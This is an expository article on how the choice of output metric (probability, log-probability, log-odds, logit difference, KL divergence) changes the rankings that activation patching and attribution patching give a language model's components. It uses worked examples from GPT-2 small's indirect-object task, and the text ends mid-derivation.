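# Which numerical scale to use when ranking the causal importance of a model's components

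## Interventions on a model and the scales that score them

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does by working out what its internal parts do. Much of this work starts with ranking the network's components, meaning any parts that researchers can change separately, such as attention heads or neurons. They change each component in turn, run the network again and record how far the output moves. They then treat the components with the largest effects as the ones that matter for the behaviour they are studying.

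A language model's output is a long list of numbers, one for each word or word fragment that could come next, and there are several sensible ways to reduce how far an intervention moves that list to a single score. One can measure the change in the probability of the right answer, in the logarithm of that probability, or in the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities. One can also measure the distance between the whole list before and after the intervention. These scales do not always rank the components in the same order.

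### How components add up to a prediction

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, the standard design for such models, every token position has a long vector called the residual stream. The stream begins as an encoding of the token. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so the stream is the sum of the original encoding and the outputs of all the layers so far (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*).

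A layer consists of attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of neurons that processes each position separately. Elhage and colleagues showed that each head in a layer computes its own vector independently of the others, and that the layer's attention output is the sum of these vectors. GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers of 12 heads each, so 144 heads add to the same stream.

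At the final position the model multiplies the stream by a matrix, the unembedding, and gets one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. This score is the token's logit. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities. If z(i) is the logit of token i, its probability is

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum running over all tokens j.

The unembedding is linear, so what a component adds to the residual stream becomes an addition to the logits. This is only approximate when a normalisation step rescales the stream just before the unembedding. The softmax is not linear. Every probability depends on every logit through the denominator, and adding the same constant to all the logits changes no probability.

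*Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook for the interpretability library TransformerLens, gives GPT-2 small a sentence that starts with John and Mary going to the store and ends at "John gave a bottle of milk to". The token "Mary" gets a logit of 18.09 and a probability of 70.07%, followed by "the" (15.38, or 4.67%), "John" (15.35, or 4.54%) and "them" (15.25, or 4.11%). The logit for "Mary" is 2.74 higher than the logit for "John", and exp(2.74) is about 15.5, which matches the ratio of their probabilities up to rounding.

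### One prompt, three runs

That sentence is an example of indirect object identification, the task that *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) uses to study GPT-2 small. Each prompt mentions two people, one of whom acts, and the model should name the other. A shorter version is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", with the answer "Mary".

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, with an average lead of 3.56 logits. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, since words like "the" and "them" are also reasonable continuations. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the John and Mary sentence as its example, reports an accuracy of 79.7%. The same model can therefore look nearly perfect or mediocre depending on the measure,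 even before anyone intervenes on a component.

To find out which components produce the answer, researchers mostly use activation patching. An activation is the vector that a component outputs on a particular input, and patching means overwriting it with the activation that the same component had on some other input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs of the model:

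1. In the clean run, the model processes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it processes a near-copy with a different answer. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" will do: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" calls for "John".
3. In the patched run, it processes the corrupted sentence again, but with one component's activation replaced by the saved clean one. Everything downstream of that component recomputes as usual.

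If the patch shifts the model's output toward "Mary", the component carries information relevant to the choice between Mary and John. The researcher then repeats the third step on the next component.

The TransformerLens notebook does this with eight similar sentences. In the clean run, the right name's logit exceeds the wrong name's by an average of 3.55. In the corrupted run, the average difference is −3.55, because the corrupted sentences are the clean ones with the roles swapped. The gap between the two runs is therefore 7.10 logits. If patching some head moved the average from −3.55 to −1.42 (a made-up figure), the effect would be 2.13 logits, or 30% of the gap. Many papers report that percentage instead of the raw effect.

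The choice of corrupted sentence determines which components the experiment can detect. Both sentences above contain John and Mary, and both call for a person's name next. A head that only signals "a name comes next" has much the same activation in both runs, so patching it has almost no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list half a dozen ways to corrupt the John and Mary sentence, each of which traces something different. For instance, replacing every name with an unrelated one detects components that a simple swap misses. Because an effect is always specific to a pair of prompts, the claim that a head is "important" is incomplete unless the pair is named.

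### Noising, denoising and ablation

The procedure above, called denoising, puts a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether restoring one component is enough to bring back the right answer. Noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the clean activation is necessary for the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy case to show that noising is not just denoising run backwards.

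If a component C needs both A and B to produce the answer, denoising either one alone doesn't restore the answer, because the other is still corrupted. Noising either one breaks the behaviour, so noising identifies both. If C needs only one of the two, noising either one alone has no effect, because the other is still intact, while denoising either one restores the answer.

This kind of redundancy occurs in real models. Wang and colleagues disabled all the heads that copy the right name to the output, and the right name's lead fell by only 5% because other heads, which they named backup name movers, took over. A researcher who relied on that experiment alone would have dismissed the original heads, which were the most important part of the mechanism.

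Noising also starts from a run in which the model favours Mary, while denoising starts from one in which it favours John. On any scale that flattens out near its limits, the starting point affects the score.

Ablation is cruder than patching between two prompts and needs no second prompt. Zero ablation replaces a component's activation with zeros. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, and they note that zero is an arbitrary value because later components may depend on the average activation as a constant input. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a reference set of texts, which removes only the information that varies across the set. For the reference set, Wang and colleagues used sentences of the same form with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats and no single answer is right. Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend patching between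 two prompts over either kind of ablation, because a well-chosen pair isolates one difference and tends to keep activations closer to values the network produces in normal use.

### The scales

The effect of any intervention is the output after the change minus the baseline output, with both on a stated scale. The baseline is the clean run for noising and ablation, and the corrupted run for denoising.

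The table shows the score of one hypothetical intervention on five scales. The baseline is the TransformerLens sentence, where "Mary" has a probability of 70.07% and "John" 4.54%. The intervention noises a head, which lowers the logit for "Mary" by exactly 1 and leaves every other logit unchanged. Here p is the probability of "Mary", P and Q are the distributions over all tokens before and after the intervention, and logarithms are natural.

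| Scale | Formula | Before | After | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | p | 0.701 | 0.463 | −0.238 |
| Log-probability | log p | −0.356 | −0.771 | −0.415 |
| Log-odds | log(p / (1 − p)) | 0.851 | −0.149 | −1.000 |
| Logit difference | z(Mary) − z(John) | 2.74 | 1.74 | −1.00 |
| KL divergence | Σ P(i) log(P(i) / Q(i)) | 0 | 0.116 | +0.116 |

Cross-entropy loss, which training minimizes, is log-probability with its sign reversed, so a paper that ranks heads by "increase in loss" is using the log-probability scale.

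Log-odds and logit difference agree in the table only because the change affected Mary's logit alone. Log-odds compares Mary with all other tokens together. Logit difference compares Mary with John alone, and it equals the logarithm of the ratio of their two probabilities, since the softmax denominator cancels. Noising a second hypothetical head raises John's logit by 1. This again lowers the logit difference by 1, but it lowers the log-odds by only 0.23 and the probability by only 0.05, because John had little probability to begin with. The two heads are equally important by logit difference, but the first is more than four times as important as the second by probability.

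Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one whole distribution is from another. It is never negative, so on its own it does not show whether a change helped or hurt the right answer. In a denoising experiment, Zhang and Nanda take the corrupted run's divergence from the clean run and subtract the patched run's, so a patch that brings the output closer to the clean output gets a positive score.

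All of these scales are in current use. *V-SEAM* (2025), a study of models that process both images and text, ranks attention heads by change in probability. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) ranks them by rise in cross-entropy. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) uses logit difference, on Zhang and Nanda's recommendation, and *Weight Patching* (2026) uses KL divergence to check its own score. Other papers use variants of these scales. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) first selects heads by the change in the target token's logit, without subtracting a competing token's logit. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) studies numerical answers that span several tokens, so it sums the token log-probabilities for each of two candidate answers and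 takes the difference.

### What a ranking decides

These rankings affect what counts as the mechanism. A circuit is a subset of components that researchers propose as the part of the model that performs a given task. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of finding circuits, note that the search often consists of scoring every component and keeping those above a threshold, which leaves the rest out of the explanation. Wang and colleagues' circuit for the John and Mary task has 26 heads, and they report that it recovers 87% of the full model's logit difference. The same circuit might not recover 87% of the probability. Mueller and colleagues also use logit difference, and concede in a footnote that no choice of metric is perfect and that "the metric defines the task".

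Researchers then use the scores to change the model. *V-SEAM* rescales the heads it ranks highest to improve the model's performance. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that passes one set of component scores to separate modules for changing the model, with uses including pruning, editing, steering and selective fine-tuning.

Pruning deletes parts of a model to make it smaller, and a poor ranking of those parts can make the pruned model much less accurate. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) pruned attention heads from small models that reason in writing before they answer. One ranking scored each head by how much its mean ablation raised the loss on the final answer, and another used the loss on the written reasoning. These models have usually stated the answer in their reasoning, so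 they are almost certain of it by the time they give it, which left the first ranking almost nothing to measure. After 40 of 336 heads were removed from one model and 44 from another, accuracy on grade-school maths problems was 27.6 and 32.2 percentage points lower with the answer-based ranking than with the reasoning-based one. Two larger models gave no clear result. Mishra varied the tokens but used the log-probability scale throughout, so the experiment shows the effect of a poor ranking but doesn't compare scales. The reason the answer-based ranking failed is still relevant to choosing a scale, because log-probability has almost no room to rise once a model is nearly certain.

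Suppose a head ranks first in a list by logit difference and tenth in a list by probability. The prompts, runs and activations behind the two lists are identical, and only the arithmetic at the end differs. Zhang and Nanda found a similar case in GPT-2 small, where a head looks important by logit difference but not by probability. Medicine has the same problem, since a drug can look more useful to one group of patients by ratio and to another by difference. *Death or survival, which you measure may affect conclusions* (Shannin and Brumback, 2022) gives a real example from early COVID-19 deaths in Mexico and Italy. The gap between the countries was worse by ratio for patients in their forties (8.33, against 2.39 for those in their sixties), but worse by difference for patients in their sixties (14.7 percentage points, against 6.6). Both calculations were correct, but someone with beds for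 only one group would still have had to choose which to use, as would a researcher with two lists of heads and a model to prune.

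## How one change in the logits reads on each scale

The probability, log-probability and log-odds scales each turn logits into a score that depends on a single number, so we can use simple algebra to work out how large a given change in the logits will look on each scale.

### One number behind three scales

Let a be the answer token. Its log-odds are

l = z(a) − log Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum running over all tokens j other than a.

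The second term rolls all the competing tokens into one combined logit, so l is the answer's lead over the rest of the vocabulary. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(z(a)) gives the probability in terms of l, and taking the logarithm gives the log-probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−l))

log p = −log(1 + exp(−l))

A score's sensitivity is its derivative with respect to l, or how much the score moves per unit of l when the change is small. The sensitivity is 1 everywhere for log-odds, exp(−l) / (1 + exp(−l)) = 1 − p for log-probability, and p(1 − p) for probability. In the John and Mary sentence, where "Mary" has a probability of 70%, a small change in log-odds moves log-probability by 30% as much and probability by 21% as much.

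The table follows one fixed change, an increase of 2 in the log-odds, from five different baselines.

| Baseline log-odds | Probability before and after | Change in log-odds | Change in log-probability | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.002 → 0.018 | 2 | 1.984 | 0.016 |
| −2 | 0.119 → 0.500 | 2 | 1.434 | 0.381 |
| 0 | 0.500 → 0.881 | 2 | 0.566 | 0.381 |
| 2 | 0.881 → 0.982 | 2 | 0.109 | 0.101 |
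| 6 | 0.9975 → 0.9997 | 2 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Probability saturates at both ends. The same logit increase raises it by 38 percentage points in the middle of the table, by under 2 at the bottom of the scale and by 0.2 at the top. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly warn that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Log-probability saturates only near p = 1. It rises by almost the full logit increase from a baseline logit of −6, but by only about a thousandth of it from a baseline of 6.

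In the last row, the two scales give the same value to three decimal places because log p is very close to p − 1 when p is near 1. Switching from probability to log-probability therefore makes almost no difference on a prompt where the model is already confident, as in Mishra's answer-based pruning test.

Heimersheim and Nanda show the effect in a patching experiment on GPT-2 medium with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". Around layer 17, a modest rise in the logit difference corresponded to a jump in probability. In later layers, both probability and log-probability levelled off, although the model's confidence could still have grown substantially.

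When a change starts in a flat region of a scale, it is harder to see if it is small. Noising a head that drops the log-odds from 6 to 4 lowers the answer's probability by less than 0.02. If the log-odds instead fall from 6 to −2, the probability falls by 0.88 and the log-probability by 2.12, which are both easy to notice.

Logit difference isn't in the table because it isn't a function of l. A small rise in the logit of another token j lowers l by p(j) / (1 − p) per unit, which is j's share of the probability not assigned to the answer. For "John" in the example sentence, this share is 0.15. Logit difference instead gives the chosen rival a weight of 1. It is linear in all the logits, so it never saturates, whereas log-odds is linear only in the answer's logit.

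### Estimating effects from a gradient

Exact patching needs a separate run of the model for every component. If each neuron at each token position counts as a separate component, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion of them to patch on one prompt of 1,024 tokens, according to *AtP*, a Google DeepMind study by Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024).

Attribution patching replaces all those runs with an estimate. It uses the gradient of the score, which gives the rate at which the score would change if each number in an activation moved slightly. The estimated effect of a patch is

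(new activation − old activation) · (gradient of the score at the baseline),

where the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The method treats the rest of the network as a straight line through the baseline. As Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, explains, one forward pass on each prompt supplies the activations, and one backward pass supplies the gradients for every component at once. Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000 times faster than exact patching for every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. Nanda's version is a denoising one, so the baseline is the corrupted run.

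By the chain rule, the gradient of any score that depends only on l is the gradient of l multiplied by the score's sensitivity to l. On a given prompt, attribution patching therefore produces the log-odds estimates multiplied by 1 − p on the log-probability scale, and by p(1 − p) on the probability scale. On each scale, the multiplier is the same for every component, so all three scales give the same ranking on a single prompt.

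Over many prompts, different scales can rank components differently, because the multiplier that converts an effect in log-odds to another scale varies with the prompt's baseline. Suppose a head has an estimated effect of −2 in log-odds on each of three prompts, whose baseline log-odds are −6, 0 and 6. In probability, its gradient estimates are −0.005, −0.5 and −0.005, so the undecided prompt supplies 98% of the total. An average of gradient estimates in probability therefore mostly reflects prompts on which the model was undecided. In log-probability, the estimates are −1.995, −1 and −0.005, so the prompt the model gets wrong counts most and the one it confidently gets right counts for almost nothing.

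The multiplier is also only the slope at the starting point, and the slope changes as the log-odds change. Suppose a patch takes the log-odds from 6 to −2, which lowers the answer's probability from 99.8% to 12%, and the log-odds fall in a straight line as the activation moves from its old value to its new one. Attribution patching in log-odds then gives the exact effect, −8. In log-probability, it multiplies −8 by the starting slope of 0.0025 and gives about −0.02, but the true effect is −2.12, more than 100 times larger.

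This sort of error is a false negative, an important component that looks unimportant. Nanda considers false negatives much worse than false positives, because researchers usually check the top of the list with exact patching and so catch components that rank too high but miss those that rank too low.

### Why KL divergence gives zero

KL divergence from the clean run is the extreme case. With P as the clean distribution and Q as the current one, the derivative of the divergence with respect to the logit of token j is Q(j) − P(j). At the clean run Q and P are the same, so every one of these derivatives is zero, and so is the gradient at every activation in the network. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, reach the same conclusion without the algebra. The divergence is never negative and equals zero at the clean run, which makes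 the clean run a minimum, and a smooth function has no slope at its minimum. (What is left there is curvature, which is why small changes register in KL roughly as their square.)

A noising experiment with this score would give every component an estimated effect of exactly zero, even the hypothetical head that lowers Mary's logit and has a true effect of 0.116. Syed and colleagues avoided the problem by using task-specific scores such as logit difference. Denoising also avoids it, because the corrupted run is not at the score's minimum.

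Another solution is integrated gradients, which averages the gradients at several points between the two runs. The gradient is zero only at the clean end of the path, so the average is informative. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a version of this for KL divergence. Averaging also helps with ordinary saturation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which scores components by the log-probability of the right answer, describes the plain estimate as unreliable wherever the gradient at the clean activation is close to zero, and gives averaging as the remedy. *EAP-GP* (2025) replaces the straight path between the two inputs with an adaptive one to reduce the influence of the flat regions. Its performance declined beyond about five steps.

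### Saturation inside the network

Switching to logit difference doesn't guarantee an accurate gradient estimate, because other parts of the calculation can be curved too. Syed and colleagues compared attribution patching with exact patching on edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another, in a small model that completes Python documentation. Even with a task-specific score, the correlation was weak (R² = 0.27), and the slope of the best-fit line suggested that the estimates were about twice the true effects. For the outlying edges they examined, the true effect levelled off as the activation moved from its clean value to its corrupted one, so a straight-line estimate from the clean value was too large.

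Surprisingly, the same estimates worked well for their intended purpose, finding circuits. On two of the three tasks, Syed and colleagues recovered previously published circuits better with these estimates than with an established search method that uses exact patching. As they point out, human researchers identified those circuits imperfectly, so matching them is weak evidence that the estimated effects are right.

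Kramár and colleagues gave the first systematic account of what goes wrong inside the network, and identified two causes of false negatives. They studied Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They mainly used noising and measured effects by the negative log-probability of the answer.

The first is saturated attention. An attention head weights each earlier token by comparing a query vector with that token's key vector and putting the resulting scores through a softmax. When only one key changes, its token's attention weight w follows the same S-shaped curve that links log-odds to probability. The weight's sensitivity to the token's score is w(1 − w), which is close to zero when the head attends to the token almost completely or hardly at all. A patch that would shift the head's attention to another token can therefore have an estimated effect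 near zero, whatever scale the researcher uses at the output.

To fix this, they compute the attention softmax exactly, with the new query or key, and use the gradient only for the part of the network after it. Doing this for all the queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes. In their tests on a factual prompt about cities and countries, it removed most of the false negatives among attention components.

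The other cause is that a component's direct effect on the output can nearly cancel its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 5.0 and the indirect effect is −4.5, so the true total is 0.5. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 5.0 − 4.95 = 0.05, a tenth of the true value.

To disrupt the cancellation, Kramár and colleagues recompute the estimate once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer set to zero, and average the absolute values. They checked the cancellation explanation on the three neurons that this method helped most. In two, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, as cancellation would predict. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there was between indirect routes.

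They also briefly tested whether the output scale matters. They note that logit difference might suit attribution patching better because it is linear in the final logits, but that it depends on the choice of rival token. On John-and-Mary-style prompts in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, they compared estimated and true ranks on three scales, including logit difference and log-odds, and concluded that their method was not sensitive to the choice. Because each estimate was compared with the true effect on the same scale, this doesn't show that the true rankings agree across scales.

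The estimates looked notably worse for denoising than for noising patching, and Kramár and colleagues had no satisfactory explanation. Saturation at the output is an unlikely cause, since log-odds and logit difference don't saturate and the problem appeared with them too.

### Measuring the error and correcting it

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, set out to predict when the estimates fail. They write the true effect as the attribution estimate plus two further terms:

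true effect = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder.

Here δ is the change in the activation and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the score. The middle term is the error due to curvature along the direction of the patch. The remainder shrinks with the cube of the patch's size, so for small patches the middle term makes up most of the error.

Zhang and Wang argue that this curvature comes mostly from the network downstream of the component. They found that the full-network curvature was 2 to 66 times larger than the curvature of a neuron's own activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, far worse than leaving them uncorrected.

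For this reason, Zhang and Wang criticize earlier remedies, including that of Kramár and colleagues, for correcting only local effects. In their own comparison on a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the earlier method cut the typical error on attention heads from 4.4% to 2.9%, and theirs cut it to 1.0%. The comparison may not be entirely fair, because Zhang and Wang had to rebuild the earlier method from its written description, and their account of how it handles cancellation doesn't match the procedure Kramár and colleagues describe.

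The formula leads to a reliability score, which is the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the attribution estimate. A score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. The score is a rough test for single components. In the same Pythia model, flagging scores above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off.

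The correction adds the curvature term to the estimate. A second backward pass computes the product Hδ directly, without writing out the Hessian, which would be far too large. When the patch is large, Zhang and Wang divide it into several smaller steps and apply the correction at each one.

In the earlier example, where the patch takes the log-odds from 6 to −2, the plain estimate in log-probability was −0.02 and the true effect was −2.12. Adding the curvature term once improves the estimate only to −0.10, because the curvature, like the slope, is nearly zero in a saturated region. Splitting the change into five steps and adding the term at each one brings the estimate to −2.07.

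Zhang and Wang tested the correction on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. In all their main experiments, they used the log-probability of the correct next token as the score. They report the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
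|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect objects | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction works very well in the first two rows. In the third row, the patches were so large that a single step overshot and doubled the error. The estimates for factual recall barely improved in any of the larger models, and an error of 57% on the five most important components seems too large to call the estimate corrected.

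Zhang and Wang checked how much of this error comes from log-probability itself, using 128 neurons in the last layer of the Pythia model. Plain attribution patching had an error of 40.9% in log-probability, 38.9% in logit difference and 33.3% in the answer's raw logit. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so most of the error was present on every scale. The errors for probability and log-probability were nearly identical, as the chain rule predicts for small changes, because the true effect and the estimate shrink by the same factor and the relative error stays the same. However, single neurons in the last layer move the output very little, so the result may not hold for a head that shifts the log-odds by several units.

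A follow-up scored in logit difference supports the same conclusion. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that the errors of many components on one prompt share a sign, and that a given component tends to have a similar error on every prompt of a task. Such errors don't average out over more prompts, but they are predictable. By measuring a few prompts exactly and adjusting the rest, the researchers cut the error in average effects on factual recall by 75% to 79%.

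### How well the rankings survive

Errors in the sizes of effects don't matter to a researcher who only wants a ranking, as long as the order is right. Zhang and Wang measured the agreement between the rankings from attribution patching and exact patching with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of components that both methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau ranged from 0.35 for Pythia-410M on indirect objects to 0.72 for Gemma-2-2B, a smaller relative of the Gemma model in the table, on factual recall. Zhang and Wang call this agreement strong. Without ties, a tau of 0.35 means that the two methods order about a third of all pairs differently, and 0.72 means that they order about one in seven differently. Many of those pairs will be heads with almost no effect, whose order hardly matters.

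The size of the errors in the estimates is a poor guide to the accuracy of the ranking. Gemma-2-2B on factual recall had the best overall ranking even though its top five estimates were off by 52%. The second-order correction made the estimates much more accurate in some settings but changed tau by no more than 0.015 in any comparison. It improved rankings near the cut-off, where a difference of a few places decides whether a head belongs to a circuit.

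Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small is the clearest case. On the indirect object task, exact patching gave it an effect of 0.765 in log-probability, the seventh largest of the 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads, so picking a circuit of that size from the attribution patching ranking would have left this head out. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

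## When a change of scale reorders components

Exact patching avoids the errors of gradient estimates, but two exact rankings of the same heads can still differ if they use different scales. Probability, log-probability and log-odds always give the same ranking when heads are ranked by their signed effects on one token in one prompt. The rankings can differ when effects are ranked by absolute size, averaged over prompts, or measured relative to a rival token.

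### One prompt, one order

Suppose a researcher patches heads one at a time on a single prompt and records the answer's log-odds, l, after each patch. The answer's probability and log-probability both rise whenever l rises, and subtracting the baseline doesn't change the heads' order because the baseline is the same for every head. All three scales therefore rank the heads identically, from the one that helps the answer most to the one that hurts it most, even where probability saturates.

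The relative sizes of the effects still differ between scales, which matters when selecting heads with a cutoff. If one head raises l by 3 and another raises it by 1.6 in a denoising experiment with a baseline of −3, the weaker head has 53% of the stronger one's effect in log-odds, but only 33% in probability (0.150 against 0.453). A rule that keeps every head with at least half the largest effect would therefore include the weaker head in log-odds but drop it in probability. Keeping the top ten heads would give the same ten on both scales. Zhang and Nanda use a cutoff, counting a head as detected if its effect lies two standard deviations from the average over all heads.

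### Ignoring the sign

Many methods rank components by the absolute size of their effects. The edge method that Syed and colleagues tested sorts edges by the absolute value of their scores and keeps the top k. This makes sense because a component that works against the right answer is still part of how the model behaves. GPT-2 small has two such heads, known as negative name movers, on the John and Mary task.

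Suppose the baseline is l = 2, which is a probability of 88%. One head raises l by 1 and another lowers it by 0.8. The KL figures here assume that the other tokens keep their probabilities relative to one another.

| Scale | Head that raises l by 1 | Head that lowers l by 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | +1.000 | −0.800 |
| Log-probability | +0.078 | −0.136 |
| Probability | +0.072 | −0.112 |
| KL divergence | 0.0409 | 0.0410 |

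The helpful head comes first in probability, log-probability and log-odds when we rank effects with their signs. When we rank them by absolute value, it stays first in log-odds but falls to second in probability and log-probability. KL divergence has no sign, and here it gives almost a tie.

The order changes because a probability of 88% has more room to fall than to rise. From l = −2, the same two changes give +0.150 and −0.062 in probability, so the helpful head ranks first again, by a larger ratio than in log-odds. In a denoising experiment, the answer usually starts with a low probability, so harmful heads can lower it only slightly. Zhang and Nanda use this to explain why they found a negative name mover with logit difference but not with probability.

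Researchers disagree about whether a ranking should ignore signs. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues has two measures, both based on the share of the full model's performance that circuits of different sizes recover. Methods score well on the first by finding components that help with the task, and the benchmark's code ranks edges by signed score for this goal. Methods score well on the second by finding components with any strong effect, so that a perfect circuit matches the model's performance without exceeding it. For this goal, the code ranks edges by absolute score. Mueller and colleagues consider both goals valid.

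*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects to absolute scores. If a method correctly identifies an edge as strongly harmful, the edge's large absolute score puts it in the circuit, where it can lower performance and worsen the method's result. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, also found that absolute scores can let in too many harmful edges, so they tried reserving a share of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores. The objection is reasonable, but this remedy is unreliable. On validation data, the change alone brought the circuits closer to the full model in three of six model-task combinations and moved them further away in the other three. One clear advantage of signed rankings is that, on a single prompt, they don't depend on which of the three scales the researcher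 picked.

### Averaging over prompts

Most rankings use many prompts. Zhang and Nanda, for instance, averaged each head's effect over 500 sentences. As with gradient estimates, the order of the averages can differ between scales even if all three scales give the same order on every sentence.

A change of scale can reorder components even with only two prompts. Take a model that is undecided on one prompt (l = 0) and confident on the other (l = 6). Noising head A lowers l by 1 on the undecided prompt only, and noising head B lowers l by 3 on the confident prompt only. The table gives the average effects, with the same assumption about KL as before.

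| Scale | Head A | Head B | More damaging when noised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −0.500 | −1.500 | B |
| Log-probability | −0.310 | −0.023 | A |
| Probability | −0.116 | −0.022 | A |
| KL divergence | 0.060 | 0.019 | A |

Head B has three times the effect of head A in log-odds, while head A has five times the effect of head B in probability and 13 times in log-probability. There is no mistake in any of these numbers. Noising A takes the answer from 50% to 27% on the undecided prompt, and noising B takes it from 99.8% to 95.3% on the confident one. (Averaging the probabilities first and then converting the average to log-odds would give different numbers again.)

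The order can change even if every prompt has the same baseline. Suppose both prompts start at l = 0, noising head C lowers l by 1 on each, and noising head D lowers l by 2.5 on just one of them. On average, noising D has the larger effect in log-odds (−1.25 against −1.00) and log-probability (−0.94 against −0.62), but noising C has the larger effect in probability (−0.231 against −0.212). Probability saturates near zero, so one large drop in l can reduce average probability less than two moderate drops.

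Averaging can also make the scales disagree about whether a component helps or hurts. If a patch raises l by 1 on the undecided prompt and lowers it by 2 on the confident one, the average effect is −0.5 in log-odds but +0.108 in probability. Nikankin and colleagues found mixed signs like these when they estimated edge scores on ten samples of data. In GPT-2 on the John and Mary task, 9.1% of edges had a positive score in some samples and a negative one in others. The figure was 6.5% for a small Qwen-2.5 model on multiple-choice questions. They didn't vary the scale, so these figures reflect only the choice of data.

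Accuracy is an extreme case because it counts a small shift in full if it changes the model's top answer and ignores a much larger shift that doesn't. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about whole circuits. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs of equally large circuits from four discovery methods, the circuit with the better KL divergence score was worse at reproducing the model's behaviour. Some of these reversals probably have nothing to do with scale, because the two scores came from different prompts and the paper traces some of the reversals to the intervention itself.

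### Bringing in a rival token

Logit difference can disagree with the other scales on a single prompt, even with all the signs kept, because it isn't a function of l. For example, a vocabulary might have three tokens, "Mary", "John" and "the", with equal logits, so each has a probability of one third. The answer is "Mary" and the chosen rival is "John". Patching one head, a name booster, adds 2 to the logits of both names. Patching another, a John suppressor, subtracts 1 from John's logit.

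| Scale | Name booster | John suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | +0.135 | +0.089 |
| Log-probability | +0.340 | +0.237 |
| Log-odds | +0.566 | +0.380 |
| Logit difference | 0 | +1 |
| KL divergence | 0.327 | 0.097 |

Probability, log-probability and log-odds must agree, and they rank the name booster first because it takes probability away from "the". Its effect on logit difference is zero because it raises both names' logits equally. If the vocabulary held only the two names, logit difference would equal log-odds, and this disagreement couldn't arise.

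A head that boosts every name equally scores zero on logit difference, which Zhang and Nanda count in that metric's favour. They argue that such a head may well be important but doesn't belong in a circuit for choosing between two names. A researcher who wants to know why the model says "Mary" at all would want to include it. A head that only suppresses "John" gets full credit on logit difference, even though it leaves the logit for "Mary" unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend looking at the logits separately to see which moved.

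The ranking also depends on the rival token. With "the" as the rival instead of "John", the name booster has an effect of +2 and the John suppressor has an effect of 0. Two researchers could both report logit differences for the same two heads on the same prompt and rank them in opposite orders if they chose different rivals.

### When every increasing scale agrees

When effects are averaged over prompts, an exact test can determine whether a change of scale could reverse the ranking of two components. The test applies to signed effects on any scale that rises with l, including probability, log-probability and log-odds.

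Let l(i) be the baseline log-odds on prompt i, and let a(i) and b(i) be the log-odds after patching components A and B. On a scale f, with n prompts, the average effects are

effect of A = (1/n) Σ [f(a(i)) − f(l(i))]

effect of B = (1/n) Σ [f(b(i)) − f(l(i))]

Both contain the same baseline terms, which cancel when we subtract one effect from the other:

effect of A − effect of B = (1/n) Σ f(a(i)) − (1/n) Σ f(b(i))

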